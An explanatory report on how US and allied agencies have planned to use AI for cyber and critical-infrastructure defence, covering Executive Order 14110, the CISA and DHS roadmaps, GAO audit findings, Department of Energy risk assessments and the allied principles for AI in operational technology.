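# Government plans for using AI in cyber and critical infrastructure defence

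## Background: the agencies, the documents and the terms

Since 2023 the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and several allies have published plans for using artificial intelligence to defend computer networks and critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and telecoms. The plans range from a single agency's statement of its intentions to presidential orders. Much of the American work from 2023 and 2024 was based on an order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, and later plans have replaced it.

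The draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) from NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the overlap between AI and cybersecurity into three areas: protecting AI systems from attack, using AI to defend networks, and countering attackers who use AI. Plans for AI in defence belong to the second area, but officials often cover all three in one document and rarely separate them. A document with "AI" and "cybersecurity" in its title may therefore contain very little about defensive use.

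### The agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, describes itself on its *Artificial Intelligence* page as the nation's cyber defence agency and the national coordinator for critical infrastructure security. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications and protects the networks that carry classified and military information. The Department of Energy leads on securing the power grid and other energy systems and oversees 17 national laboratories. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds early-stage research for the military, sometimes through prize competitions.

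In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises public bodies and companies and helps them through serious incidents. It is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency and rough counterpart of the NSA, so one British agency does work that the US splits between CISA and the NSA. The AI Security Institute, a research body within the UK government, tests what advanced AI models can do, including hacking.

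### How much force each document carries

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | An agency, about its own plans | Nobody outside the agency |
| Use-case inventory | An agency, listing the AI applications it runs or is developing | Nobody; it is a record |
| Guidance | Standards bodies and security agencies | Nobody, unless a regulator or a contract adopts it |
| Binding operational directive | CISA | Civilian federal agencies |
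| Presidential memorandum | The President | Officials of the executive branch |
| Executive order | The President | Officials of the executive branch |

Agencies' AI roadmaps are worth reading alongside their inventories, which are evidence of what they do in practice rather than what they hope to do. Federal agencies publish inventories because a December 2020 executive order told them to, as CISA (2023) noted in its AI roadmap.

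An executive order has no more legal force than a presidential memorandum. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) holds that the legal effect of a president's action depends on its substance, not its form, and that both kinds of document stay in force under a new president until someone changes them. In practice, they differ in how public they are. Executive orders of general applicability and legal effect must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, whereas many national security directives stay classified for years or decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). The name for these directives also changes with the administration. President Biden issued National Security Memoranda, and President Trump issues National Security Presidential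 Memoranda.

Both instruments have two weaknesses as tools for defending infrastructure. First, they direct federal officials, but private companies and local authorities run much of the infrastructure. An order therefore reaches a water utility only where an official already has legal power over that utility. Richards (2021) notes in *Executive Orders* that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue orders, and that their legal effect varies with the circumstances. Second, only Congress can appropriate money, so an order can set a deadline that a department has no budget to meet.

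### The chain of defensive tasks

Defenders' work follows a rough sequence. They look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. They then remove them, usually by writing, testing and installing a patch, which is called remediation. They also monitor their networks for intrusions. When they find one, they contain it by cutting off the affected machines and accounts, then restore service from clean copies. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a common reference for security planning, groups this work into functions, which *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. "Govern" covers decisions about who is responsible and what risk is acceptable.

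When one step of cyber defence speeds up, work tends to pile up at the next. A tool that doubles the number of flaws an agency finds gives little protection until someone installs the patches, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw is on unpatched machines.

The queue is longest in operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST counts industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems as OT, and says OT is used in all critical infrastructure. In a typical OT system, a sensor takes a measurement such as the pressure in a pipe, a controller compares the reading with a target, and an actuator opens or closes a valve. Some systems repeat this loop every few milliseconds.

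NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) explains why plants cannot patch their systems automatically, as office computers usually do. Both the vendor and the plant's owner have to test an update thoroughly before anyone installs it. The owner must then schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, because stopping the system can stop production, and may have to revalidate the system afterwards. OT commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office IT, so some equipment runs on an operating system that the vendor no longer patches. Owners cannot always add security software either, because some vendors' contracts forbid third-party software and an old controller may lack the memory to run it.

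Using AI to find flaws faster probably helps a power station less than it helps an office, because finding flaws was never the slow step in securing a power station. Using it to monitor the network looks more attractive because this can leave the equipment alone, although NIST warns that many OT systems lack even error logging, which gives a monitoring system less data to work with. Automatic containment is riskier in OT than in an office, because wrongly disconnecting a controller may stop a pump, while wrongly disconnecting a laptop interrupts one employee's work for an afternoon. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable and considers human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations.

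### Three kinds of AI

American law defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. This definition covers both a spam filter and a model that can write a compiler, so readers can tell very little from the word "AI" in an official plan about what the government intends to buy or build.

A purpose-built system does one task or a narrow family of tasks. The standard example in cyber defence is anomaly detection, where software learns what normal activity on a network looks like and flags departures from it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, and the same model can review code, explain a suspicious file and draft the incident report. Officials who wrote about frontier models in 2023 therefore had in mind far weaker systems than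 those of late 2026.

A pipeline is software that splits a job into fixed stages and uses one or more models as components, often beside conventional tools. An agency checking an old file-transfer program might first make it crash with a fuzzer, a conventional tool that feeds a program malformed input. A frontier model then reads the crash record and the source code and drafts a patch. Ordinary test software applies the patch to a copy of the program, replays the input that caused the crash, and runs the program's usual tests. The model is capable of many other tasks, but here it only drafts the patch and does not control what happens next. This pipeline's function is nearly as narrow as that of a purpose-built system, but its quality depends heavily on the general model, which the agency can swap for a newer one. It therefore falls between the other two categories, and a plan that mentions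 only "AI tools for patching" could mean any of the three.

American documents from the last months of 2026 may use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". President Trump signed an order making this change in federal usage on 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, reports that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still using "AI". A tool that a federal plan calls "superintelligence" is not necessarily more capable than one previously called AI.

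### Five questions for comparing plans

Documents this different in length and legal force are hard to set side by side. Five questions help:

1. Which defensive function do the authors put first: finding flaws, fixing them, watching networks, containing intrusions or recovering?
2. Do they expect purpose-built systems, frontier models, or pipelines that contain such models?
3. How much autonomy do they allow? A system may only advise, may act once a person approves, or may act alone.
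4. How verifiable is the output, meaning how cheaply and surely can someone check that it is right?
5. Does anything stand behind the plan in the way of funds, deadlines or measures of success?

Verifiability is the least familiar of these. Suppose an AI system reports that a certain input crashes a mail server, and supplies the input. An engineer can run the server on a spare machine and try the input. The test takes minutes, anyone can repeat it, and it shows whether the report is true. After patching the server, the engineer can repeat the test. However, the test doesn't show whether an attacker could use the crash, and a patch can stop one crash without fixing the underlying mistake.

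Suppose a different system reports that a workstation at an electricity company sent an unusual amount of data to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning. This might be theft, a new backup service or a contractor working late. The analyst can search the logs, if there are any, and ring the contractor, but cannot repeat the night's events to test an explanation. Many such alerts end without a firm answer.

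High traffic volume makes the problem of false alarms worse. For example, if a network has a million connections a day, ten of them hostile, a detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless connections will raise about 1,009 alerts a day. More than 99 per cent of those alerts will be false, even though the detector is good by most standards.

The answers to the third and fourth questions should depend on each other. A government can let software do more by itself when checking its work is easy and conclusive, because the check catches mistakes before they do harm. If nobody can determine whether the system was right, having a person approve each step offers some protection, though less than it seems if that person has a thousand alerts to review.

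On the fifth question, counts of alerts processed or tools installed measure only activity. It is much harder to establish whether fewer intrusions succeeded, and CISA acknowledged in its 2023 roadmap that choosing measures of effectiveness was a challenge.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. The order is 36 pages long in the Federal Register, and section 4.3 covers critical infrastructure and cybersecurity.

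Most of that section concerns the risks of AI. Agencies that regulate critical infrastructure, together with the lead department for each sector, had 90 days to assess how using AI might expose their sectors to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and had to repeat the assessment at least once a year. The Treasury had 150 days to publish best practices for financial institutions. Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners. It also had to set up an advisory board of outside and government experts.

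The guidelines were advisory, but within 240 days of their completion the national security adviser and the White House budget director were to coordinate work towards making all or part of them mandatory. If Homeland Security had finished the guidelines on the last day allowed, the 240 days would have ended on 23 December 2024, four weeks before the new president took office.

The shorter part of the section covers the defensive use of AI. Biden told the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security each to complete a pilot project within 180 days, Defense for national security systems and Homeland Security for other government systems. The pilots were to test AI capabilities, "such as large-language models", for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in critical government software, systems and networks. Each department had to report within 270 days, by 26 July 2024, and describe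 the vulnerabilities found and fixed. CISA ran the Homeland Security pilot.

This short passage does rather well on the five questions. It puts finding and fixing first, and these are also the easiest tasks to check. It names general-purpose language models as an example without excluding other kinds. It includes two deadlines and a result that officials can count. Its only wording on autonomy is that AI should "aid" the work, and the section provides no money.

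The order also gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan tools for testing whether AI models could produce threats to critical infrastructure and energy security, and 180 days to publish a report on AI's potential in planning and running the electric grid. White House staff had 270 days to draft a national security memorandum on AI. Companies building the largest models had to report their safety tests to the government, including tests of how well a model could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them. The two pilots were meant to put AI's skill at discovering vulnerabilities to defensive use.

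President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), along with 77 other actions of his predecessor. The revocation ended the instructions but did not undo what agencies had already done under them. Trump told two of his policy directors to review that work and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate, and gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that parts of Trump's own Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, resemble the order he had revoked.

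## The CISA and Homeland Security AI roadmaps, 2023–2024

CISA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* in November 2023, within weeks of Executive Order 14110. It covered the agency's work on AI through 2024 and combined tasks from the order with CISA's own projects. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent, published a roadmap for the whole department in March 2024. Both plans included commitments to use AI to defend networks, but most of their content covered other topics.

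### Five lines of effort

CISA divided its plan into five "lines of effort" with 24 objectives between them, and proposed one measure of success for each line.

| Line of effort | Objectives | Main subject | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use AI responsibly to support CISA's mission | 6 | CISA's own use of AI, including for cyber defence | More responsible uses of AI tools across CISA's work |
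| 2. Assure AI systems | 6 | The security of AI software that others build and run | Closer adherence to CISA's guidance |
| 3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | 3 | Attackers who use AI, and attacks on AI systems | Number of publications and engagements |
| 4. Collaborate and communicate | 5 | Policy work with other agencies and foreign governments | Share of guidance written with partners |
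| 5. Expand AI expertise | 4 | Recruitment and training | More AI expertise among staff |

None of the 18 objectives in lines 2 to 5 is about using AI as a defensive tool. In line 2, CISA planned to assess how adopting AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable, a task set by Biden's order. It also planned to handle flaws in AI systems through the existing processes for software flaws. These were coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher and a vendor arrange a fix before the public learns of the problem, and entry in the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue. Another objective extended CISA's "secure by design" campaign to AI developers. The campaign aims to make manufacturers responsible for the security of their products, so that customers don't have to make up for poor design.

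Line of effort 3 in CISA's roadmap comes closer to defence, but it relies on meetings and publications. CISA planned a new group, JCDC.AI, within the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its channel for working with companies. The group would share information about AI-driven threats and might bring AI providers and infrastructure operators together to plan for particular risks. Under line 4, CISA would attend interagency meetings, draft policy positions and write guidance with foreign counterparts. Under line 5, it would recruit interns, fellows and staff, and train employees in the legal, ethical and technical aspects of AI.

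This balance arose because CISA regarded AI as a kind of software to which "fundamental security practices still apply", and built the roadmap on its existing programmes. Those programmes mostly advise other organisations on securing their software, so most of the roadmap also concerned advice to others.

### What the plan promised on defence

Three of line 1's six objectives are mainly about running CISA's own AI safely: governance and oversight, procedures for when an AI system fails or causes harm, and limits on bias. The other three (1.2, 1.3 and 1.6), an eighth of the roadmap's objectives, directly concern defensive use.

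Objective 1.2 was to collect, review and rank possible uses of AI in an inventory. CISA wanted the inventory to include improvements to its infrastructure defence programmes and proposals to collect data for training models. The mention of training data suggests that CISA expected to develop some purpose-built systems of its own as well as buy finished products.

Objective 1.3 was a strategy for adopting newer AI technologies. CISA would direct research towards gaps in its capabilities, set up a secure testbed and write technical requirements for cyber uses. These steps matter for verifying that tools work. For example, it's hard to reject a detector for raising too many false alarms if nobody set an acceptable daily number beforehand.

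Only objective 1.6 was about using AI for cyber defence, and even there CISA promised to "explore the identification, testing, evaluation, and deployment" of AI capabilities, including some for detecting vulnerabilities in critical government software, and to record the lessons. This was a weaker version of the pilot that Biden had ordered, with no deadline and no mention of fixing the vulnerabilities.

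The roadmap therefore gives little detail on most of the five questions. It puts finding flaws first, although a definition at the back also lists threat detection and prevention among CISA's existing uses of AI. It states no preference between purpose-built systems and general models, and mentions generative AI only as a subject for workplace guidance. It sets no limits on the autonomy of defensive tools, though CISA hoped human network defenders would use AI to stop threats early. It also gives no budget for any of its objectives.

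These tools were also for CISA's own staff. The agency offered infrastructure operators advice on adopting AI safely, but no objective committed it to supplying them with AI defences. This leaves a gap for the smallest operators. *Bridging Cybersecurity Gaps in Small Business Security Operation Centers* (Sekiteri, 2024) quotes a trade association of more than 250 rural telecoms carriers, which said that small companies like its members could rarely spare their staff for more than a couple of hours of cybersecurity work a week. Such a carrier might benefit if CISA used AI to produce warnings faster, but it would have little time to read guidance about securing AI systems.

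### Counting uses instead of results

One outcome CISA wanted from line of effort 1 was for its defenders to deal with threats to critical networks "before damaging intrusions occur". CISA proposed to measure this by the increase in responsible uses of AI tools, which does not show whether intrusions were prevented. Ten chatbots that summarise meetings would raise this count more than one system that found serious flaws in a federal payment network.

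Line 3 has the same problem. More publications and engagements might make infrastructure safer, but CISA could meet the target without any operator changing anything. The measure for line 2, adherence to guidance, is better because it at least depends on what other organisations do.

CISA acknowledged this weakness, calling the measures "notional" and promising more specific ones in its annual operating plans. It also distinguished measures of effectiveness from measures of performance, which record only how much work an agency has done. A more useful test for objective 1.6 would have compared the time between discovering a flaw and installing the patch on similar systems with and without the new tool.

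### The use-case inventory

DHS had published a department-wide list of AI uses since 2022, a precedent for the inventory promised in objective 1.2. The first edition contained 21 uses. Two concerned cybersecurity, both at CISA, according to *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. By November 2023 the list had grown to 50 uses.

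Both 2022 cyber entries were parts of Automated Indicator Sharing, a CISA service that passes information about threats between government bodies, companies and foreign partners in real time. A typical item might be the internet address of a server that criminals use to control infected computers. The first tool, Automated Scoring and Feedback, shows whether other sources support each submission and how confident the submitter is. The second, Automated PII Detection, searches submissions for personally identifiable information, such as a name left in a suspicious email. It flags possible matches, and an analyst decides whether they are personal information and whether to remove them.

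Both tools help people share what they have already found. This is useful, but neither tool detects intruders or software flaws, and both fall short of the roadmap's description of AI stopping attacks. The table compares them with two later uses of AI at CISA.

| System | Function | Kind of AI | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Scoring and Feedback | Helps recipients judge threat reports | Predictive model, which CISA staff did not consider AI | Operating in 2022 |
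| Automated PII Detection | Flags personal information in threat reports | Purpose-built language processing | Operating in 2022 |
| Internal chatbot | General help for staff | Generative AI | In use by the 2024 inventory |
| Vulnerability-detection pilot | Finds flaws in government software | AI-enabled detection tools | Pilot; report delivered July 2024 |

DHS first developed the two sharing tools in 2015, although the versions in the 2022 inventory had been running for less than six months. FedScoop reported that the chatbot appears in the department's 2024 inventory. An internal chatbot is mainly an office tool, though analysts may well use it for cyber work.

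The short list from 2022 is weak evidence that CISA was doing little with AI, because federal rules exclude classified and sensitive uses, as well as research and development, from the inventories. An agency has good reason to treat a new intrusion detector as sensitive, since attackers who know what it looks for can try to avoid it. The inventories therefore probably understate the use of AI in cyber defence more than in areas such as customer service.

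The department published its 2025 AI inventory in January 2026. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that law enforcement was the most common use, and that the immigration and border agencies made extensive use of facial recognition and other biometric tools. CISA is one part of a very large department, so the total number of entries is a poor measure of progress in cyber defence.

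### What the auditors found

To examine how DHS managed its cyber AI, GAO selected for review both cyber tools in the department's published 2022 AI inventory. In July 2023, after a series of interviews and document requests, CISA staff told the auditors that they had not developed one of the two, Automated Scoring and Feedback, as AI and did not consider it to be AI.

The mistake went uncorrected because nobody was responsible for catching it. The office of the department's chief technology officer received 79 submissions from DHS agencies and cut them to 21, removing uses that were sensitive or purely for research. It compared the descriptions with a legal definition of AI and spoke to experts in the agencies that had submitted them, but it relied on those agencies to decide whether a system was AI. CISA's engineers told GAO that they did not understand how to get an entry removed. The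 tool was still on the public list in November 2023.

The department's technology officials argued that the scoring tool met the definition of AI in a 2019 defence act, which includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". A predictive model could plausibly qualify under wording that broad. GAO nevertheless accepted the view of the tool's builders that it was not AI. The more serious finding is that two offices in one department disagreed about what counted as AI and had no procedure for settling the question, so readers of the inventory could not know which standard had been applied to an entry.

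GAO then assessed Automated PII Detection against 11 practices from its own framework for accountable AI. CISA had fully implemented four, including consulting the people affected and following relevant laws, and had implemented five others to varying degrees. It had not implemented the remaining two, which were documenting where the data used to develop the tool came from and assessing whether those data were reliable. These gaps matter because a privacy filter developed on American names and telephone numbers may miss foreign ones.

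DHS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, and GAO lists them all as implemented, with actions dated between September 2024 and January 2025. CISA now tracks the number of detections, the false-detection rate and the time between detecting personal information and sending the cleaned report. Analysts can follow these figures on a dashboard. They are better measures than any in the roadmap because a false-detection rate can show that a tool is getting worse.

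This tool is much easier to check than an intrusion detector, because an analyst who sees a flagged phrase can usually tell at once whether it is someone's name. Missed names are harder to count because the tool doesn't bring them to the analyst's attention, so CISA tests it on samples with varied name and number formats. The tool only flags passages, and a person decides what to do with them. CISA's testing procedures list this reliance on human review as a limitation.

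DHS issued new guidance for its AI inventory in October 2024. Each agency in the department now has an inventory manager who must consult technical staff about whether a system belongs on the list, and a department-level official reviews the submissions. GAO closed its recommendation because this procedure existed, but that does not show that later inventories were accurate. FedScoop found that after the January 2026 release, DHS changed some of the ratings that mark a use as "high-impact", and Customs and Border Protection lowered one without giving a reason.

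### The department-wide roadmap and its pilots

The DHS roadmap of March 2024 was more concrete than CISA's about which technology to try. It announced three pilots of large language models, and the department worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects*. The pilots adapted general-purpose models to particular jobs.

None of the jobs was cyber defence. Federal News Network (2024) described all three:

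- US Citizenship and Immigration Services would train officers to interview applicants, including refugees and asylum seekers.
- The Federal Emergency Management Agency would help local governments draft the disaster plans that they need in order to qualify for certain funds.
- Homeland Security Investigations would help its investigators search through documents and pick out important information.

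The same roadmap included a separate cyber defence project, in which CISA would evaluate AI for "cybersecurity vulnerability detection and remediation" and send a report with recommendations to the Secretary of Homeland Security. This restored the word "remediation", which CISA had left out of objective 1.6. AFCEA's *DHS Releases AI Roadmap for 2024* places the project in the department's first line of effort, alongside the language-model pilots and technology for inspecting cargo and vehicles without opening them. DHS thus treated finding flaws as one AI application among several, and assigned its named language-model pilots to offices that work largely with interviews and documents.

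Other parts of the roadmap could have helped cyber defenders indirectly. The department planned a "sandbox" in which selected staff could experiment with language models, and a testbed for independent assessments of AI systems. The sandbox mattered because DHS barred employees from entering protected internal data into commercial chatbots. That rule would have kept most network logs and incident reports out of the most capable models then available. The department also planned to invite vetted researchers to look for vulnerabilities in its systems, in an exercise called HackDHS.

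DHS had tested all three language-model pilots by October 2024. Its published findings were modest, judging by Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden's AI order* (2024). The emergency agency learned that users needed to understand AI better before it could become part of their work. The investigators found that open-source models gave them flexibility to experiment. The immigration pilot received the most praise, with officers saying the tool was easy to use.

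The immigration pilot also suggests why its results are of little use in judging language models for cyber defence. Michael Boyce, who directed the department's corps of AI specialists, wanted the simulated applicants to "hallucinate" and be slightly inaccurate, because real interviews through an interpreter are confusing too. Invented details made the exercise more realistic, but in an incident report they could lead a defender to disconnect the wrong machine. Trainees' approval is a reasonable test of a training tool, but a team that wants to use a language model on network alerts needs to know how often the model is wrong.

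### What CISA completed

The main public account of progress is CISA's *2024 Year in Review*. It lists milestones reached since the roadmap and does not go through the 24 objectives one by one. Most of the milestones belong to the lines about securing AI and working with partners:

- In January 2024 CISA completed the first annual assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure sectors, which fed into DHS guidelines for infrastructure operators.
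- In June it brought together more than 100 experts from government, industry and other countries to rehearse a security incident involving AI. A second exercise followed in September, and CISA used both to prepare a playbook for sharing information about such incidents.
- In November it became a founding member of TRAINS, a task force of federal agencies that tests advanced AI models for national security risks.

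In August 2024, CISA appointed its first chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein, a senior adviser at the agency who had helped write the roadmap (Axios, *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer*, 2024).

The review's only milestone on defensive use of AI came in July 2024, when DHS sent the White House a report on CISA's pilot of AI for detecting vulnerabilities in government systems already in use. The review does not say how many flaws the pilot found or fixed. It does give results for CISA's other programmes, none of which CISA attributed to AI. Security researchers who reported flaws through CISA's disclosure platform helped agencies fix more than 861 vulnerabilities that year. CISA also sent 2,131 warnings to organisations in the early stages of a ransomware attack, and a service that blocks connections to malicious addresses stopped 1.26 billion of them.

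These figures provide a baseline for judging AI tools. A tool that helped agencies fix a few dozen more flaws a year would have been a useful addition to the disclosure platform, while several hundred more would have changed the scale of the work. CISA found it difficult to measure AI's effectiveness, but it was already collecting the figures needed for this comparison.

CISA has since stamped "ARCHIVE" on every page of the roadmap. It has also archived the 2024 review, with a notice that the contents may not reflect current policy. The agency later lost staff and adopted a new strategy in 2026.

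## AI in energy and industrial control systems

CISA's roadmap mostly concerned software that runs on ordinary computers. Power stations, pipelines and waterworks are a harder case, because a wrong command can damage equipment or cut off a service. American and allied agencies have published several documents on AI in such facilities since 2024. Their advice is mostly about keeping the AI itself from causing harm, and much less about using AI to catch attackers.

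### The Department of Energy's assessment

The Department of Energy carried out the energy sector's part of the AI risk assessments that Executive Order 14110 required. It released a summary of its findings on 29 April 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024). The department considered benefits as well as risks. The main beneficial uses were:

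- forecasting, such as predicting tomorrow's demand or the output of a wind farm
- fault detection, such as spotting a transformer that is about to fail
- grid operation, where software helps control-room staff balance supply and demand
- security monitoring.

Only security monitoring is cyber defence, but it has much in common with fault detection because both compare current readings with a learned model of normal readings. A utility that has collected clean data for one has already done some of the preparation for the other.

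The department sorted the risks into four classes.

| Class of risk | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Unintentional failure of an AI system | A demand forecast trained on mild winters goes wrong in a record freeze |
| Attack on an AI system | An intruder feeds false readings to a fault detector until it treats them as normal |
| Hostile use of AI | An attacker uses a model to write code that disrupts a substation |
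| Compromise of the AI software supply chain | A utility installs a model that someone tampered with before delivery |

AI can fail without being attacked, so a utility that buys it for protection also adds a possible cause of outages.

The listed uses mostly suit predictive models, which estimate a number or a category from past measurements. When CISA compared the assessments from all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, it found that the most common uses also involved predictive AI, although the lead agencies thought generative AI might change that.

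These first assessments were weakened by gaps that GAO found in Homeland Security's guidance to the lead agencies. A revised template from August 2024 closed only some of them. It still did not fully cover how to identify potential risks, including their likelihood. A list of risks without likelihoods gives a utility little help in deciding what to fix first. CISA planned another update in time for the assessments due in January 2025. That month, Biden also ordered a pilot of AI for defending energy infrastructure.

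### Homeland Security's guidelines for operators

DHS published safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators in April 2024, and CISA led the work. The lead agencies had reported more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. CISA grouped these uses into ten categories: operational awareness, performance optimisation, automation of operations, event detection, forecasting, research and development, systems planning, customer service automation, modelling and simulation, and physical security.

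Cyber defence has no category of its own. An intrusion detector would presumably count as event detection, as would software that detects leaking pipes. The lead agencies named cyber defence, along with logistics and quality control, among the long-standing problems that AI might help with.

Operators had so far adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated. They used it less for functions with more uncertain output or more complex logic, such as forecasting, optimisation and simulation. This order is sensible because operators who already automate a function have usually worked out what to do when the automation fails.

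The guidelines cover three types of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install them. To deal with these, DHS asked operators to follow the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A gas company buying a leak detector might apply them like this:

1. Govern: the company makes a named executive responsible for the detector's safety.
2. Map: engineers write down where they will use it and what happens if it misses a leak.
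3. Measure: they test it on known leaks and keep a record of its misses and false alarms.
4. Manage: they add controls for the worst risks, such as routine patrols of the pipeline.

A small operator can do the mapping itself, but it usually can't inspect a vendor's model. DHS therefore told operators to identify where they depended on AI vendors and to agree with those vendors on who would handle which safeguards, according to Duo's security news site. That advice works only if the vendor is willing to negotiate, and a rural water district has little bargaining power.

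### The roles and responsibilities framework

In November 2024 DHS addressed this division of labour in a second document, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, written with the advisory board that Biden's order had created. The framework makes recommendations for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. The law firms Baker McKenzie, Alston & Bird and Morrison Foerster each summarised these recommendations. The table gives the main ones for the first three groups, which build and run the systems.

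| Group | What DHS asked of it |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet hardware and software suppliers; control access; test systems and report vulnerabilities; watch for anomalous activity; plan backups with customers who run critical services |
| AI developers | Control access to models; look for risky capabilities, including autonomous activity and cyber skills; test for failure modes and bias; give customers enough information to assess risks; support independent assessment of higher-risk models |
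| Infrastructure operators | Secure existing IT; evaluate each use of AI; involve people appropriately in consequential decisions; include AI in incident plans; share performance data; keep redundant systems |

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) divided responsibilities between AI developers and infrastructure operators according to what each can find out. A developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, but only the operator knows which pump will overheat if the model gives bad advice. DHS left operators to decide how much human involvement was "appropriate", while later allied guidance is more specific.

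DHS also ranked risks by how far the damage could spread. The lowest level was failures at a single site that impair a local service. The next two were harm to a whole sector and harm that crosses sectors, and the highest was nationally significant risks, such as widespread threats to safety or help in making weapons. A faulty model that is a local problem at one waterworks could become a problem for the sector if hundreds of utilities relied on it. This is a reason to watch how many operators build on the same few frontier models.

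The three groups' duties included almost nothing about adopting AI as a defence. They applied to people who had already decided to use AI, and all were voluntary. Morrison Foerster contrasted this voluntary approach with the European Union's AI Act, which imposes legal obligations on high-risk systems, including AI safety components in critical infrastructure.

The Homeland Security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, expected the board's members to adopt the framework and persuade others to follow. He predicted that it "will endure", according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. Baker McKenzie thought the framework was more likely to last than the board, because industry had helped write it. Two months later, Trump revoked the underlying order, which removed the federal mandate for the work. Companies that had adopted the recommendations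 could still follow them.

### The allied principles for operational technology

The most detailed official advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), came a year later, on 3 December, from a much wider group. CISA wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre, the NSA, the FBI, and agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. BP and several security companies contributed. It focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, which are programs that can plan and act by themselves.

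They first sorted AI uses by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's computers into levels, from the machinery up to the head office.

| Level | What it contains | AI uses the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Controllers for individual machines | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies locally or help keep a known safe state |
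| 2 | Control screens for one process | Predictive models that warn operators of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Monitoring for the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work; threat detection using OT and IT data together |

Predictive models typically belong in levels 0 to 3 and language models in levels 4 and 5, the business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies mention using AI to detect threats, choose ways to harden systems and even carry out "autonomous defense" only in these business networks, away from the plant's machinery.

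#### What each principle asks

Under "Understand AI", the agencies say operators should know how AI systems fail, who is responsible for them at each stage from design to maintenance, and how to run the plant without them. Staff who rely on a model for years may lose the skill to do the same work by hand. The agencies suggest training staff to check the model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

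"Consider AI Use in the OT Domain" begins with whether the plant needs AI. The agencies advise operators to consider an established tool first if one can do the job. Their example is a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. It aims to cut downtime by 25 per cent, cut maintenance costs by 15 per cent and improve equipment effectiveness by 10 per cent, and it requires that false alarms be rare. These are much better measures than those in CISA's 2023 roadmap, because installing the software is not enough to meet them.

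Network diagrams and equipment lists stay useful to attackers for years, so operators should be careful about sending them to a model that someone else hosts. Operators should also ask vendors where AI is built into their products, whether the equipment can work without a constant internet connection, and how to switch the AI features off.

Under "Establish AI Governance and Assurance Frameworks", the agencies want senior managers, plant engineers and security staff to share decisions about AI. They recommend testing AI on a dedicated test system first, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the live plant. They acknowledge that existing technical standards for AI mostly suit office IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that plants require. Operators who follow the advice may still find that the product they want to buy has no certification available.

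The final principle concerns oversight and failure. Operators should list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, and define safe limits for the equipment. They should also add the AI's possible failures to their safety procedures and incident plans, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing it.

#### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). They say AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate, inventing a plausible but false answer. They also note that engineers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question can produce different answers. This is a problem for safety engineers, who want a shutdown system to do the same thing every time.

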